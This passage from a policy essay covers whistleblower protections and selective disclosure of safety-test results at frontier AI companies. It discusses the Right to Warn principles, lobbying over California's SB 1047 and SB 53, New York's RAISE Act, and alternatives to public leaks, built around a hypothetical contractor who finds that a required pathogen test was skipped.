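A company that has sole control over which evidence it publishes can also mislead people without making a false statement. Suppose one developer runs ten safety tests and passes them all, while another runs twenty, passes ten and publishes only those ten. Their system cards would look equally reassuring. In an August 2024 letter to California's governor, Anthropic (2024) wrote that companies had detailed safety plans, but the public and lawmakers had "no way to verify adherence to these plans". SB 53 has since banned materially false statements about compliance, but officials still need evidence to prove that a statement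 is false.

The main objection is that insiders select evidence too. The contractor could leak the missing test and leave out an email in which a specialist explained why an earlier result was good enough. A careless or angry contractor might post the whole folder, including the pathogen questions, and nobody could withdraw it. These are strong arguments against a right to leak anything to anyone, but weaker ones for trusting the company's selection, since the company has at least as much at stake. The public is better off when each side can correct the other, and better still when somebody neutral can read the whole folder.

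### The four Right to Warn principles

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) tried to strike a balance between these arguments. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

1. **No bans on criticism about risks.** The company will not make or enforce them, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
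2. **An anonymous channel.** Current and former employees can take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation, and can verify that the process is anonymous.
3. **Open criticism.** They can also raise concerns with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. **Public disclosure as a last resort.** The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

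Companies have partly met the first two principles. OpenAI and Anthropic have dropped non-disparagement clauses from their standard agreements and set up anonymous reporting lines, but the reports go to the companies' own officers. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for 'right to warn'* reports that a week before the letter, OpenAI had announced a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its board members. The signatories wrote that they did not think special corporate structures were enough. No leading company appears to have publicly accepted the fourth principle, and OpenAI's policy still lists media leaks as misconduct.

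#### Testing the fourth principle

The fourth principle is the hardest to accept because the company must promise in advance not to punish people who publish its secrets. Hilton and colleagues agree that nobody should reveal confidential information unnecessarily, and that people should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. Until then, they want employees to remain free to go to the public. An adequate process would have to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and no leading company appears to run one. On a strict reading, employees could therefore still go straight to a newspaper.

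The letter also does not define failure. If a report about the missing test got no reply for three months, the process would clearly have failed. But if the board read the report, consulted specialists and decided that an earlier test was good enough, it would be unclear whether the process had failed or the person who reported the problem had simply lost the argument. A company could reasonably fear that everyone who lost an argument would claim a right to publish.

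Without the fourth principle, however, a company could set up an anonymous channel and ignore every report it received. Executives have a reason to respond if those reports might become public. A narrower promise could keep that pressure. It might protect people who reasonably believe there is a serious danger or a breach of a published rule, have told a regulator and waited a fixed period, and publish no more than necessary. It would cover a sentence about the missing test, for example, but not the whole folder.

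The letter's principles also leave a gap because they cover only current and former employees. A company could honour all four and still end the contractor's work for speaking up.

### Lobbying over whistleblower laws

Legislators can require such protections when companies do not offer them voluntarily. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws that contained them. Anthropic's position is the easiest to trace because some of its letters are public.

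In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) proposed changes to SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor later vetoed. It said whistleblower protections made sense, but wanted them to cover only employees who reported false statements about a company's safety plan or failures to follow it. It feared that broader wording would lead to "spurious" whistleblowing that leaked intellectual property. It also wanted to exclude contractors, who it said could include "anything from data labelers to food vendors". Anthropic's version would have protected an employee who reported the missing pathogen test, but not a contractor who did the same. In August, Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it still called the whistleblower protections "overly expansive".

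SB 53 initially dealt with the fair point about food vendors. According to a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill then covered outside organisations and their employees only if their services related to catastrophic risk. It also protected only what they told the attorney general, a federal authority or the developer. Legislators still removed contractors from the bill in September. The committee wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and that red-teamers and auditors had lost protection as a result.

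The business groups argued that existing law already set a clear standard by protecting people who reported illegal acts. They thought "danger" was too subjective, especially in research, where experts often disagree about what is risky. This is a reasonable objection to protecting vague warnings, but it doesn't justify giving a contractor who reports a breach of the law less protection than an employee who reports the same breach.

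Anthropic supported the final version of SB 53 and praised its "clear whistleblower protections". In its announcement, the company said it preferred the bill's disclosure requirements to the previous year's technical mandates.

The public cannot tell who asked for the September changes. San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that legislators replaced dozens of lines of the bill between September 2 and 5. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, could not recall the details, and a legislative committee withheld any records of direct communication with his office. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had raised concerns that insiders could cause economic and public relations harm. Economic harm may involve real trade secrets, but bad publicity is not a good reason for secrecy, because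 true reports can cause it as easily as false ones.

New York also dropped special whistleblower protections from its RAISE Act. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the original section covered contractors and subcontractors. Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, said that state labour law already covered most or all of the same conduct, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*. New York's general whistleblower law supports his argument because it covers many individual contractors, so the contractor in the invented case might be safer in New York than in California.

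### Alternatives to a public leak

The contractor has several options between silence and a newspaper. Each deals with a different part of the problem.

#### Telling a regulator

The contractor could call the California attorney general's whistleblower hotline. During the initial review, officials must keep the identities of the caller and the employer confidential. They could later ask the company for the whole folder, including any email that explains the missing test. They could do this without making the pathogen questions public, which addresses most of the arguments for secrecy.

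It does less for the contractor, whom California's whistleblower statutes usually do not protect. If only four people had opened the folder, the company might guess who called. The public might also never hear about the test. The contractor could instead report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But a skipped test that has hurt nobody is not normally a "critical safety incident", and the office can choose whether to review reports from the public.

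Anthropic now wants to require some outsiders to report risks. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft under which evaluators would register with the US Commerce Department and have to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The reports would give officials a source of information that the developer does not control. But the draft deals with imminent disasters, such as the release of a biological weapon, so an evaluator who found only a missing test would probably not have to report it.

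#### Asking an independent expert

AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously question independent experts they help choose. Insiders describe the problem without revealing confidential information. For example, a contractor might ask, "Can a developer safely rely on a pathogen test of an earlier model after adding new biology data?"

The expert might say that this is normal for a minor update but dangerous after a major one. The contractor would then know what to look for, and might avoid a false accusation. This is an easy way to catch mistakes before anyone's reputation suffers. But the expert cannot check the files or make the company run the test, and a very specific question could reveal which company the contractor works for.

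#### Publishing after a delay

An agreement modelled on the usual 90-day delay before disclosing security flaws could let the contractor describe a problem after a fixed period, even if the company had not dealt with it.

Delaying disclosure protects the public when attackers could exploit a flaw, but it may mainly protect the company when the problem is a skipped test, because customers keep using the untested model in the meantime. A sensible agreement would let the contractor tell officials about a skipped test immediately and tell the public after a much shorter delay, perhaps the time the company needs to run the test. The company could then announce the mistake and the result together. If the result was alarming, it could withhold the dangerous details and still say that it had withdrawn the model.

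#### Exempting warnings from the contract

A company could also write an exception into its confidentiality agreements. The July version of SB 53 would have banned contracts that stopped providers of risk-related services from telling the authorities about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the bill's transparency rules. A company could adopt that rule voluntarily.

A company could also let contractors state publicly whether it had completed the tests its framework requires, while keeping the questions, answers and names confidential. METR already has a comparable right to say whether redactions affect its conclusions. With such a clause, a contractor could write, "The company launched this model without a required pathogen test." The company could reply that it had relied on an earlier result, and outside experts could ask to see that result.

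The exception would need careful wording, because "risk-related" could cover both bioweapons and rude chatbots. A list of permitted statements would be clearer, though it would miss problems nobody foresaw. Few individual contractors could negotiate either version, so the company would have to include it in its standard terms. Even then, a company that couldn't sue a contractor for speaking could still hire somebody else for the next project.
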